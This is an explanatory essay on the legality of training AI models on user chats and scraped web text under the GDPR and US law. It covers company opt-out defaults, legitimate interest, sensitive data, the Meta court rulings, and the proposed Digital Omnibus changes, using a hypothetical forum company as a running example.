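The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on chats by default, but the evidence for Amazon is weaker. Amazon's privacy policy does not mention AI training, and the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. They contradict themselves on Google, listing an opt-out in their comparison table but writing in the text that the company gives users no clear way to opt out.

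The retention periods have exceptions. All six companies appear to keep at least some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Google disconnects chats that its human reviewers have read from the user's account and keeps them for three years. Only Microsoft stated that it removes details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses from chats before training.

A study of company policies by King and colleagues shows how much work a careful user would have to do to understand them. OpenAI described its practices across at least six documents, and in nearly every case King and colleagues found that secondary documents included practices the main policy left out. Because the study examined policies, it cannot establish what companies do with the data.

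### Children's conversations

The table's last column matters because Article 8 of the GDPR sets a minimum age for consent when a company offers an online service directly to children and relies on consent. The age is 16, though member states may set it as low as 13. Below the limit, a parent must give or authorise the consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check this. In a country that keeps the limit at 16, a 14-year-old who switches on training in Google's Gemini chatbot has not given valid consent on her own.

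Article 8 does not apply if the company relies on legitimate interest instead of consent, although the balancing test gives particular weight to children's interests. Article 8 also does not apply to a service for adults only, unless its content or marketing suggests that it is not just for adults. Anthropic did not check users' ages when King and colleagues examined its policies. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company may ask users to confirm their age or identity under the policy in force since July 2026.

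In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers only children under 13. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (Addae, Rogachova and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main requirement as verifiable parental consent before a company collects, uses or discloses a child's information. A parent can give consent through, for example, a signed form, a payment card check or a video call.

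King and colleagues infer that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI probably train on older children's chats by default, because all three accept users from 13 and none describes treating them differently. The lack of a stated difference is weak evidence, especially for Amazon, which their own table lists as not accepting teenagers.

### Defaults in 2026, for consumers and for businesses

Until 2025, unlike the other five companies, Anthropic did not train on users' chats unless they opted in, reported the material to the company, or wrote something that its safety systems flagged, according to an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*. In August 2025 it announced that it would ask consumers to let it train on their chats and coding sessions. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October to decide, after which they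 had to choose a setting to keep using Claude. The company extended data retention from 30 days to five years for people who agreed. New users choose when they sign up, but the training option is already switched on, according to Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*.

The July 2026 policy kept this choice, but if Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation, the company may still use it to improve its internal safety models after the user opts out.

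OpenAI also still trains on ChatGPT conversations unless users opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. Paying for Plus or Pro does not change this default, and opting out covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*. Anthropic's opt-out is broader because it also excludes stored chats from future training.

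Business customers get the opposite default. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or API unless the organisation opts in, and Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to its commercial services. A letter that a lawyer drafts in her firm's account is therefore excluded from training by default, but if she asks about her own divorce from a personal account, she has to opt out herself.

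King and colleagues criticise the different treatment of business clients and consumers as a two-tier system. The law partly explains the difference, since a developer normally handles a business client's data only as a processor. Business clients also have lawyers to negotiate their contracts, and few consumers do.

### Changing the rules after people have written

Anthropic applied its 2025 change only to new or resumed chats. This limit matters under US law because people rely on a privacy policy when they decide what to type. The FTC warned in a February 2024 blog post, *AI (and other) Companies*, that a company may act unfairly or deceptively if it starts training AI on users' data and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms.

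In a blog post, the FTC cited two of its own cases. In 2004 it charged Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, with changing its privacy policy to allow it to share customers' data without telling them or getting their consent. In 2023 it made a similar allegation against a genetic testing company. Neither case involved AI training, and the blog post is not a binding rule. But the same reasoning easily extends to AI training, because the FTC objects to the broken promise regardless of what the company then does with the data.

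Suppose Larkfield promised in 2020 to use conversations only to answer its users. If it rewrote the policy overnight and then trained on the old logs, it would be doing almost exactly what the FTC described. Giving prominent notice and training only on future conversations would remove most of that risk. Anthropic includes resumed chats, which is a harder case because resuming an old conversation may bring in messages the user wrote under the earlier promise.

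The technology news site VentureBeat argued that the FTC's warning came late, pointing to a change Google had already made in July 2023. Companies also often put the details of training in help pages. King and colleagues found that most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to secondary documents like these. In the EU, an email would not be enough if the company relied on consent, because a user who ignores it has not consented.

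### The dispute over defaults

Developers who train on user data by default argue that models learn from real use. OpenAI says that exposure to real-world problems makes its models more accurate and safer. Microsoft has told users that more varied conversations help its models serve regional languages and cultures. An opt-in system could produce a small, unrepresentative sample. Enthusiasts and programmers might volunteer, while people who ask about debts or illnesses might not, so the model would have less data from the users who most need careful answers.

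King and colleagues recommend that lawmakers require opt-in. They argue that most people never change a default, especially one that has no visible effect on the service, so many users who don't opt out have never made a decision. They also object to the label on OpenAI's setting, "Improve the model for everyone", which they think makes people feel guilty about refusing.

Neither side has much data on how people choose. King and colleagues did not measure opt-out rates and relied on general behavioural research. Suppose 5% of Larkfield's users change the default setting, whichever it is, and these users write a typical share of its 10 million conversations. Larkfield gets 9.5 million conversations if training is on by default and 500,000 if it is off, even though the users' wishes are the same. A high participation rate under an opt-out system is therefore poor evidence that people approve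 of the training.

Opt-in seems likely to give developers enough data for fine-tuning, where half a million conversations would be a large supply of examples. Bias in the data is a more serious concern than quantity, but an opt-out system has it too, because it loses the people who care most about privacy. Developers already accept a large gap in their data by excluding business customers. Anthropic was among the leading developers while it still required opt-in, although its decision to change suggests it expected the extra chats to be valuable.

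A company could reduce both problems by making everyone choose, with neither option preselected. Anthropic came close when it required existing users to decide before continuing. Its preselected option for new users could not count as consent under the GDPR, just as a pre-ticked box cannot. A developer that trains by default in the EU must therefore rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis, which gives people a right to object. Every company in King and colleagues' study whose policies mentioned the GDPR claimed this basis.

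## Training without consent in the EU: legitimate interest and sensitive data

A developer that relies on legitimate interest does not need people's consent to train on their text, but it must be able to justify the decision. Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR requires a lawful interest, a real need for the data, and a weighing of that interest against those of the people concerned. In September 2024, national authorities had no common position on how this test applies to AI, and the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for one. The board replied in December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*.

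The opinion lists what authorities should examine but does not approve any company or model, so the result depends on the facts of each case. For example, if Larkfield wants to fine-tune its chatbot on 10 million conversations, some of them with people in the EU, it must carry out the assessment and write it down before training starts.

### A precise interest

The EDPB accepts an interest as legitimate if it is lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and real rather than speculative. It gives the example of developing a conversational agent to assist users. Larkfield's interest in giving its German and French customers better answers fits that description. "Building AI products" would be too vague, and a plan to license the model to insurers if a market appears would be speculative.

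A commercial interest can be legitimate as long as it is not contrary to law. The Court of Justice accepted this in a 2024 case about the Dutch tennis association, which had passed members' details to sponsors for payment. Other laws can therefore affect whether a developer's interest is legitimate. The European Data Protection Board mentions the EU's ban on advertising targeted at minors and its copyright rules, so a developer that copied books illegally might fail this test before the effect on privacy was considered.

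Most developers should pass this step. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, authorities already accept AI development as a legitimate interest, but companies often find this legal basis hard to rely on. The difficulty lies in the necessity and balancing tests.

### Whether less data would do

Processing is necessary if it serves the purpose and no less intrusive method would do so. The EDPB tells authorities to pay particular attention to the amount of personal data used. If a model built without personal data would achieve the same purpose, using such data is unnecessary.

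Much depends on how well the alternative has to work. The board compares the plan with alternatives that would work "just as effectively", but in a footnote it cites a 2008 opinion in a case about Germany's central register of foreigners. In that opinion, Advocate General Poiares Maduro, an adviser to the Court of Justice, thought an alternative need only perform adequately, even if the central register was more effective. On his view, Larkfield might have to accept a somewhat worse chatbot. Authorities are more likely to follow the board's wording, under which Larkfield could keep data that make a measurable difference.

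Larkfield could test how much data it needs by fine-tuning copies of its model on 500,000, 2 million and 10 million conversations and scoring each copy on the same German and French questions. If the score stops rising at 2 million, it doesn't need the other 8 million. It can test fields in the same way, and will probably find that usernames and exact times add nothing. The results may differ for pre-training, which uses far more text. Company data protection officers convened by CIPL (2025), a policy centre that works with industry, also found that the use of legitimate interest varies with the technology and the stage of training.

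Larkfield could also use the less intrusive method of asking users for consent. In the tennis case, the Court said the association could have informed its members beforehand and asked whether they agreed. But if a company failed the necessity test whenever it could ask, hardly any company could rely on legitimate interest to use its own customers' data, and the EDPB insists that no legal basis ranks above another. The better reading is that a company that could ask fails the test only if the text of those who agree would be enough for its purpose. If 5% of users agreed, Larkfield would again have about 500,000 conversations, so its experiment would also show whether that is enough.

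### Weighing Larkfield's interest against its users'

If the experiment shows that all 10 million conversations help, Larkfield must then weigh its gain against the possible effects on the people in them. The EDPB considers the kind of data, the context and the further consequences. It treats financial and location data as highly private, although Article 9 does not list them, so a conversation about debts counts more against Larkfield than one about recipes. The number of people, the amount of text per person and the presence of children also matter. Possible consequences include the model reproducing someone's words and people censoring themselves because they feel watched. Benefits to users count in Larkfield's favour.

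A large part of the assessment is whether people could reasonably expect this use when they wrote the text. Authorities should consider, for example, whether the text was public, what privacy settings the service offered and whether the writer has any relationship with the company. A customer might expect a chatbot company to learn from failed answers, but it is less clear that she expects it to train on her account of her divorce. The board warns that a sentence in the privacy policy does not by itself show that people expect such use.

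The Court of Justice was sceptical of a similar argument in 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority. It did not rule out product improvement as a legitimate interest, but found it "doubtful" that this interest could override users' interests, particularly a child's, given the scale and impact of Meta's processing and that users could not reasonably expect it. The case concerned data gathered across many services, which is more intrusive than logging one chatbot, but critics of AI training can still reasonably cite it.

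If the balance seems to go against the developer, it can add mitigating measures. These have to go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The EDPB's examples include:

- replacing names and email addresses in the training set with invented ones;
- leaving time between collection and training, so that people can exercise their rights;
- offering an unconditional opt-out before training begins;
- deleting data on request even where the law does not oblige the company to;
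- letting people report that the model has reproduced their data.

With an unconditional opt-out, a person gives no reason and the company can't refuse. This goes further than the legal right to object under Article 21, which requires her to give grounds relating to her particular situation and lets the company continue if it shows compelling grounds that override her interests.

Suppose Larkfield emails its users in January and says that it will train on conversations they start from March. It replaces names, leaves out accounts held by minors, lets anyone refuse with one click, and waits 60 days before each training run. On those facts its interest probably prevails for ordinary conversations. Changing one fact can change the answer:

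| Changed fact | What it affects | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality stops improving at 2 million conversations | Necessity | Larkfield may use about 2 million |
| The logs date from 2020, when Larkfield promised to use them only to answer users | Expectations | Probably fails |
| The chatbot is a companion app popular with 14-year-olds | Impact on children | Probably fails unless their chats are left out |
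| Users can refuse only by letter, with reasons | Mitigating measures | Doubtful |
| Larkfield publishes the model for anyone to download | Consequences | Harder to justify, since Larkfield can no longer filter its output |

Even in the favourable version, Larkfield's case is weakest for people who appear in other people's conversations, like the brother in rehab, because its email and opt-out never reach them. Their protection depends almost entirely on what Larkfield removes or disguises before training.

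### Text scraped from other people's sites

Scraping puts everyone in the brother's position, and some people may not know that the text is online. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) apply the same three steps to scraping. They are a July draft, and the consultation on them closed on 30 October. They don't cover a company's own data, so they would apply to Larkfield only if it added pages from other forums, such as German-language ones.

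#### Before and after collection

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation requires a controller to limit personal data to what is necessary for its purpose. The EDPB suggests that, before crawling, a developer consider whether synthetic data (artificially generated text) could replace personal data, set precise criteria for what to collect, and draw up an inventory of the data. The developer would also filter out certain categories of data and exclude sites that by their nature contain certain types of data. Patients' forums are an obvious example of such sites. After collection, the developer could search for recognisable patterns such as email addresses, replace real data with synthetic data, and anonymise or pseudonymise the rest.

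The board distinguishes targeted scraping, for example of all addresses ending in europa.eu, from untargeted scraping. A targeted crawl is easier to defend because the developer can explain in advance why it needs each source, which it can't do if it follows every link.

The draft also recommends measures for accuracy. Sidley advises companies to record the date of collection, prefer credible sources and validate data before training. Dates matter for user text because a statement like "I've just lost my job" may no longer be true years later.

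#### Sites that refuse

The board's measures include leaving out websites that clearly oppose scraping, which a site can signal in a robots.txt file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. The 2024 opinion listed respecting these files among the measures that could help a developer in the balancing test, but the draft guidelines list it under data minimisation. This could matter in practice, because a measure the GDPR already requires doesn't count further in the developer's favour in that test.

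Robots.txt protects site owners more directly than writers. A woman who posts on a forum that allows crawlers has no say in its robots.txt file. To keep her posts out of training data, she has to find each developer and object.

#### Telling people, and letting them object

Article 14 of the GDPR normally requires a company that obtained someone's data from another source to inform that person, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* describes the age of the data and the number of people affected as the main considerations under the draft guidelines. A developer that uses the exception must publish detailed information on its website, including whether its sources are public or private and details of the crawler used for public ones. It should list the sources as fully as it can. The EDPB had already warned in 2024 that the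 exception applies only where its conditions are fully met, so a developer that scraped the blogs of a few hundred named people with published email addresses should probably write to them.

The right to object under Article 21 still applies, but people who don't know about the scraping won't use it. The European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion suggested that developers keep an opt-out list where people can identify themselves on particular websites, even before collection. This can work well for a blog with a fixed address, but it works badly for someone whose words are quoted by other people. Anyone who opts out must also identify themselves to a company they want no connection with, and do so again for every developer. A single list shared by all developers would help more, though someone would have to run it.

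#### Objections to the draft

Lawyers who advise companies have mixed views of the EDPB's draft guidelines. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* presents the draft as a workable list of safeguards, and says developers that use filters, published scraping lists, opt-out tools and measures against memorisation are much more likely to pass the balancing test. REVERA's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* describes the board's counterexample, a voice-cloning tool that cannot rely on legitimate interest because it was trained with no safeguards.

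privacyworld.blog's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) is more critical. It argues that the board admits how scraping works in practice but does not always adjust its requirements to match. The complaint has some force. For example, a developer cannot take an inventory of a billion pages before it has fetched them. But developers already filter pages for quality, so they can also discard pages by subject. The more serious difficulty is that filters often miss private passages that look like ordinary prose.

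Privacy advocates also have reason to object. Most of the measures take effect without the writer's knowledge, and the draft accepts that many people will never receive individual notice. A person who would have refused is therefore likely to stay in the dataset.

### The separate bar on sensitive data

Sensitive data requires more than passing all three steps. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data on health, religion, sexuality, political opinions and similar matters unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies. A controller needs that exception in addition to its legal basis under Article 6, and legitimate interest is not among the exceptions. Article 10 separately restricts data on criminal convictions.

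The two exceptions relevant to user text are explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". A woman who writes about her epilepsy on a public forum under her own name may have done the latter, but if only her friend posts about it, she has not. A developer that scrapes both kinds of post cannot easily tell them apart. Facts that a model infers from text create a further problem.

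A large corpus will inevitably contain sensitive data, because people write about illness and faith everywhere. In the 2023 Meta case, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, Article 9 prohibits processing the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies. Read literally, this ruling could make an entire web crawl unlawful because of one sentence about a neighbour's cancer.

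#### The search engine case

The EDPB bases its solution on *GC and Others* (C-136/17), decided in 2019. Several people had asked Google to remove links to pages that contained sensitive information about them. The Court held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to search engines too, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A search engine therefore does not have to check every page before indexing it. Its duty arises when it verifies a link, typically because the person concerned has asked for its removal.

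The EDPB considers that this reasoning can extend to sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally while scraping. The conditions, as Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons and REVERA describe them, are that:

- the activity resembles that of a search engine in relevant ways;
- the sensitive data are incidental and residual, and the developer did not set out to collect them;
- it is difficult or impossible to assess in advance whether such data are present;
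- the developer has safeguards against collecting and disseminating them.

The developer must check these conditions case by case. If it collects sensitive data on purpose, it needs one of the ordinary exceptions.

The comparison with search engines fits a general web crawl fairly well, since both search engines and model developers copy too many of other people's pages to read them first. It fits less well after collection, because a search engine can remove a link on request, while a developer may be unable to remove information about one person's illness from a trained model. The Court also considered the public's access to information, which depends more directly on search engines than on any one chatbot. The board addresses part of this concern by requiring safeguards before, during and after training, but a court could still find that a developer's "capabilities" include choosing what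 to train on.

#### Conversations are harder

Larkfield's chatbot conversations fit the comparison much less well. They are private, so nobody has manifestly made them public. Larkfield knows that people describe symptoms to chatbots, so the data is hard to call accidental. It can also contact its users and ask for explicit consent. The guidelines don't cover a company's own data.

Larkfield can reduce the problem by filtering. Suppose 3% of the 10 million conversations, or 300,000, mention somebody's health, and Larkfield has a classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The classifier removes 285,000 health conversations and 485,000 harmless ones. Losing the harmless ones matters little, since Larkfield keeps more than 9.2 million conversations, but 15,000 of those still mention health. These are at least residual, and Larkfield can say that it tried to exclude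 them, but under the 2023 ruling it still lacks a clear exception for them. This makes Article 9 a greater obstacle than the balancing test for a chatbot company in the EU, even one that treats its users well.

### Meta's public posts

German courts have decided some of these questions in Meta's case. In the spring of 2024 Meta told Europeans that it would train its models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, relying on legitimate interest. noyb, a Vienna privacy organisation led by the lawyer Max Schrems, complained to authorities in 11 countries. The Irish authority asked Meta to wait, and in June Meta paused the plan. The Irish authority made its request to the EDPB three months later.

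In *AI at Risk in the EU*, Arnal uses the pause to argue that the way the GDPR is implemented holds back innovation more than the regulation itself does. She points out that the UK has broadly the same law and quickly concluded that Meta could train, while the EDPB took months to produce an opinion that national authorities still had to interpret. The delay was real, but the UK regulator said that it had not approved Meta's training and that Meta had to demonstrate its compliance. Meta could start sooner in the UK largely because the regulator let it proceed at its own risk.

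In April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI models on public posts and comments by adults in the EU and on people's exchanges with its AI assistant. It notified users and offered an objection form. The Irish authority, which had obtained changes such as clearer notices and a simpler form, did not stop the plan. A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, then asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order.

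The court refused on 23 May 2025, after the summary examination usual in urgent cases. It followed the three steps closely:

- Training AI was a legitimate purpose.
- No equally effective but less intrusive method was available, because training needs large amounts of data that Meta could not reliably anonymise in full.
- Meta's interest outweighed that of its users, since it used only data that were already public, removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and gave users time to object or make their posts private.

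The court accepted that the posts would include sensitive data, some of it about people without accounts. For those people, it relied on *GC and Others* to reason that the prohibition on processing sensitive data takes effect once they ask for removal. This reasoning was more lenient toward Meta than the EDPB's later draft, which also expects developers to take measures beforehand. It is also hard on people without accounts, who may not know that a friend has posted about them.

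noyb had set out its objections in a cease-and-desist letter that month. It argued that Meta could simply ask for consent, that other developers build good models without social network data, and that a company which cannot rely on legitimate interest to target advertising should not be able to rely on it for AI. The point about other developers is the strongest, because it challenges necessity, which the court dealt with quickly. In August 2025 noyb also published a survey in which only 7% of the German users asked wanted Meta to use their data for AI. That does not prove that people didn't expect it, since people can expect things they dislike, but it does suggest that few of those who failed to object had agreed.

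The same month, the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected an urgent application by SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because SOMI had waited too long to apply. The court did not decide whether the training was lawful, so the Cologne ruling remains the fuller treatment of that question. However, the Cologne ruling came from an urgent procedure and does not bind authorities or courts elsewhere in the EU.

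### Articles 88c and 88bis

The European Commission sought to settle the matter in its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 with a new Article 88c. This would let a company rely on legitimate interest where it needs personal data for its interests "in the context of the development and operation of an AI system", as quoted in SealMetrics' *AI Act Amendments*. It could not do so where people's interests, especially children's, override its own. The company would also have to minimise the data, be more open about how it uses them and give people an unconditional right to object.

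The Commission also proposed an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in AI training sets. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting such data, and they would have to remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The exception would have replaced the uncertain analogy to search engines with an explicit rule, and it also covered data from sources other than the web.

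#### Support with conditions, then removal

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor responded in February 2026. They saw no need to add the legal basis, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, while Agence Europe (2026) reported that they were in favour provided the law included safeguards. The two accounts are compatible because developers can already use legitimate interest under the board's 2024 opinion. A new article would mainly add clarity, and the authorities wanted safeguards in exchange.

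Several industry-side analysts valued that clarity. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, counted Article 88c among the proposal's gains because it would remove legal uncertainty that has hindered European AI development, but warned that other parts of the Omnibus could bring the uncertainty back. Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, argued in an opinion article that White reports that the Commission's changes for AI training create more problems than they solve.

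The Council deleted the proposed Article 88c from its second compromise text, dated 15 April 2026. The deletion leaves Article 6(1)(f) as it is, so it would not have changed whether Meta's training was lawful. Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, therefore overstates the effect.

The exception for sensitive data remained in some form. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a revised text in May specified that the exception should not cover data collected through "prompts". This would have excluded what people type into a chatbot, including Larkfield's 10 million conversations.

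The governments were due to agree on a common position in late June. They took the item off the agenda after a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). AAVIT, a Czech technology association, and the European industry group DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the delay.

#### The return of the article

Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July, and by September a leaked draft contained the provision again, now as Article 88bis. The Council adopted it as part of its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), its main rule allows companies to process personal data to develop and operate AI without consent, on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 apply to all processing for these purposes, whatever its legal basis.

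A training set may contain sensitive data only if they are incidental and residual. A company that finds such data must delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, it must keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

noyb and its allies read the article as a general permit. noyb's *AI* (2026) says that processing "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, including for old chats and for people who were never customers, and calls this "digital expropriation". It adds that the safeguards are empty because Article 21 and the general duty to take technical and organisational measures apply already. The education unions' federation made a more specific complaint about the leaked draft. According to ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), the Council had removed the Commission's protections for children and its rules on data minimisation, transparency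 and the right to object. The federation feared that the article would create a presumption in favour of AI companies.

Cornelißen reads the article more narrowly, arguing that its reference to Article 6(1)(f) keeps the balancing test and that the article would mainly write into law what developers already do on disputed legal ground. This reading is legally more convincing because a reference to a provision normally includes that provision's conditions. Larkfield would therefore still have to run its experiment and weigh its users' interests. noyb is also slightly wrong about the right to object, which does not currently apply to every legal basis.

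The critics have a stronger case about the practical effect. Once the GDPR named AI development as an example of a legitimate interest, a regulator would find it much harder to argue that a company's interest is not legitimate. Users would also lose protection if Article 21 replaced the Commission's unconditional right to object, because a company could again ask for reasons and refuse. Larkfield's one-click opt-out would remain voluntary and would count in its favor in the balancing test.

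*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, while noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI article. Both accounts may be right, because the vote was on the whole package, and the German objections reported in the press concerned trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

#### Parliament

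Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the report largely keeps the safeguards for people's rights and for automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft. That earlier draft strengthened privacy but undid some of the measures meant to make compliance easier, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*.

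Members then proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores the amendments by their effect on privacy. On 6 October, Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps were still far apart. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, developers in the EU have to rely on the current Article 6(1)(f), the 2024 opinion and, for sensitive data, draft guidelines.

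## Reusing text that was collected for another purpose

Larkfield has held its oldest forum posts since 2012, and the people who wrote them cannot have had a language model in mind. Even if its interest in training outweighs theirs, Larkfield must also satisfy the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR. A controller must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use them in a way incompatible with those purposes.

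An organization must specify its purpose when it collects the text, precisely enough for a reader to tell which uses are covered. In a 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, the EDPB's predecessor gave "future research" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. The compatibility rule applies to later uses and allows a new purpose if it is compatible with the original one.

In a 2022 case about Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, the Court of Justice explained when a company may reuse personal data for a new purpose. After a server fault, Digi copied customers' data into a test database to find and fix errors. It then forgot to delete the copy, and a hacker reached it more than a year later. The Court looked for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the old purpose and the new one. It saw such a link between fixing errors in a customer database and providing the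 service customers had paid for, but left the final assessment to the Hungarian court. Keeping the copy after the tests had ended was a separate breach of the GDPR.

### The five factors

Article 6(4) lists what a controller must consider, among other things, when it wants to use personal data for a new purpose:

- *link*: any connection between the original purpose and the new one;
- *context*: the circumstances of collection, especially the relationship between the people and the controller;
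- *nature*: the kind of data, especially whether they are sensitive or concern criminal convictions;
- *consequences*: what the new use could mean for the people concerned;
- *safeguards*: protections such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

The article sets no weights for the five factors and no threshold for passing. A company that collected data by consent cannot rely on these factors to reuse it for something else, because consent covers only the purposes that people accepted. The company must ask again or find another legal basis that suits the new use. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft from April, this holds even when the new use is research. If Larkfield had asked survey respondents for consent to use their answers "to choose new forum topics", it could not add those answers to a training set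 just because the two uses seem related.

Larkfield never relied on consent for the forum posts themselves, so it can use the test for them. The GDPR did not exist in 2012, but the 1995 directive it replaced contained the same principle, and the GDPR now governs whatever Larkfield does with the posts of people in the EU.

### A spam filter for the same forum

Suppose the 2012 privacy notice gave one purpose, publishing members' posts and running the forum. Larkfield now wants to train a small classifier on old posts, including those moderators removed as advertising, to hold back similar posts.

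The *link* is close, since keeping out advertising is part of running a forum. Arguably, this is still the original purpose and no test is necessary. On *context*, members have always seen moderators delete spam. The *nature* of the data calls for some care because members write about their illnesses. Larkfield can leave those boards out and lose little, as a filter mostly needs examples of advertising. The most likely bad *consequence* is that the filter holds back an innocent post, which a moderator can release. As *safeguards*, Larkfield can strip the usernames, keep the filter in-house and delete the training copy afterwards. Few lawyers would call this use incompatible with the original purpose.

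### A general-purpose model for other companies

Larkfield also wants to train a language model on all 40 million posts and sell access to the model. Customers might use it to write advertisements, answer complaints or sort job applications.

The *link* between the two purposes is now weak. The posts are useful training data, but that does not connect the purposes. Larkfield could say that the forum and the model both help people find answers, but a description that general would connect almost any two uses of text.

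*Context* is more open to argument. The posts were public from the start, and members knew that strangers would read them and search engines would index them. According to Slaughter and May, the EDPB accepts in its draft scraping guidelines that, given recent developments in generative AI, people may now be aware that others could use what they publish. That may well be true of someone who posts in 2026, but a member who asked about a bicycle repair in 2012 could not have known it. Recital 50 ties people's expectations to the context in which the controller collected the data, so 2012 seems the right date for judging what that member expected.

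The *nature* of the data also counts against Larkfield, because 40 million posts inevitably discuss health, religion and family quarrels, and a long posting history can identify its author even without a name. The *consequences* are hard to judge. The effect on any single writer is probably very small, but a model can repeat some of the text it learned from, and Larkfield cannot foresee everything its customers will do with the model.

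*Safeguards* are the only factor that Larkfield can still change. It could remove names, leave out the health boards, forbid certain uses in its contracts and email every member an offer to opt out. If 200,000 accounts wrote the posts of 2012 and 40% of their email addresses no longer work, 80,000 people would not receive the offer. Larkfield could leave out the posts of everyone it cannot reach. That would leave it with less text, but it would exclude the posts of the people with the best reason to complain.

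On balance, selling a general-purpose model looks incompatible with the purpose for which Larkfield collected the posts in 2012, though strong safeguards might make it a close case. Rewriting the terms of service now would not help, because it cannot change that purpose. Larkfield would not need the compatibility test for posts that members write after a clear notice about training, since training would be one of the original purposes.

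### Where lawyers would differ

Part of the disagreement is over what Larkfield can do if it fails the test. Under Article 6(4), a company can pursue a new purpose without the test if it has consent or relies on a specific law. On a strict reading, these are the only ways to pursue an incompatible purpose. A company's lawyer might reply that Larkfield can tell people about the new purpose and rely on legitimate interest, as if it had just collected the posts. The strict reading fits the text better, because if legitimate interest could always justify an incompatible purpose, the compatibility rule would hardly restrict any private company.

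It is also disputed whether passing the compatibility test is enough for Larkfield. Recital 50 states that a compatible use needs no legal basis other than the one that allowed the collection. But the EDPB notes in the research guidelines that it and the European Data Protection Supervisor have warned against confusing compatibility with lawfulness, so a controller still has to check that the original basis suits the new use. Larkfield would be wise to do both the compatibility test and the balancing test for legitimate interest.

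An outside developer that scrapes the same forum may be in an easier position. In one of the EDPB's examples, a private institute gathers public social media posts to study a dialect. The board treats that study as the institute's own original purpose, so the first use needs no compatibility test. By the same reasoning, if a scraper collects Larkfield's posts to train a model, training is its original purpose. The scraper still needs a legal basis and must deal with the duty to inform people. Oddly, though, it avoids a test that applies to the company that knows the members and can write to them.

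No EU-wide guidance settles when a platform like Larkfield may train on its own archive. EDPB Opinion 28/2024 expressly leaves the compatibility of purposes under Article 6(4) out of its analysis, along with sensitive data, automated decisions and impact assessments, though it notes that these rules may still matter for AI models. The EDPB's draft scraping guidelines do not cover a company's own data.

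### Whether "training a general-purpose model" is a purpose at all

The duty to specify a purpose is hard to meet even for text that a developer collects today, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything that people will use it for. Requests for consent have the same problem. Stating the purpose as "training a general-purpose language model" may not give the writers enough information.

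France's data protection authority, the CNIL, first published its recommendations on developing AI systems in 2024. Under these recommendations, when a developer already knows how it will use a system, that use determines the purpose of the training. When the developer does not yet know, the CNIL accepts a purpose that describes the type of system and its technically feasible functions and capabilities. For example, a large language model that can answer questions, translate, summarise and correct text would be specific enough, while "developing a generative AI model" would be too vague on its own. The CNIL also encourages developers to name the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, the functions they have ruled out and the conditions under which others may use the system.

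In its December 2024 opinion, the EDPB similarly says that authorities should expect some detail about the purpose at the development stage, such as the type of model, its expected functions and whatever is already known about its later use. Whether development and deployment are separate purposes depends on the case. If they are, a developer can specify a purpose for training alone, but must also justify the later use.

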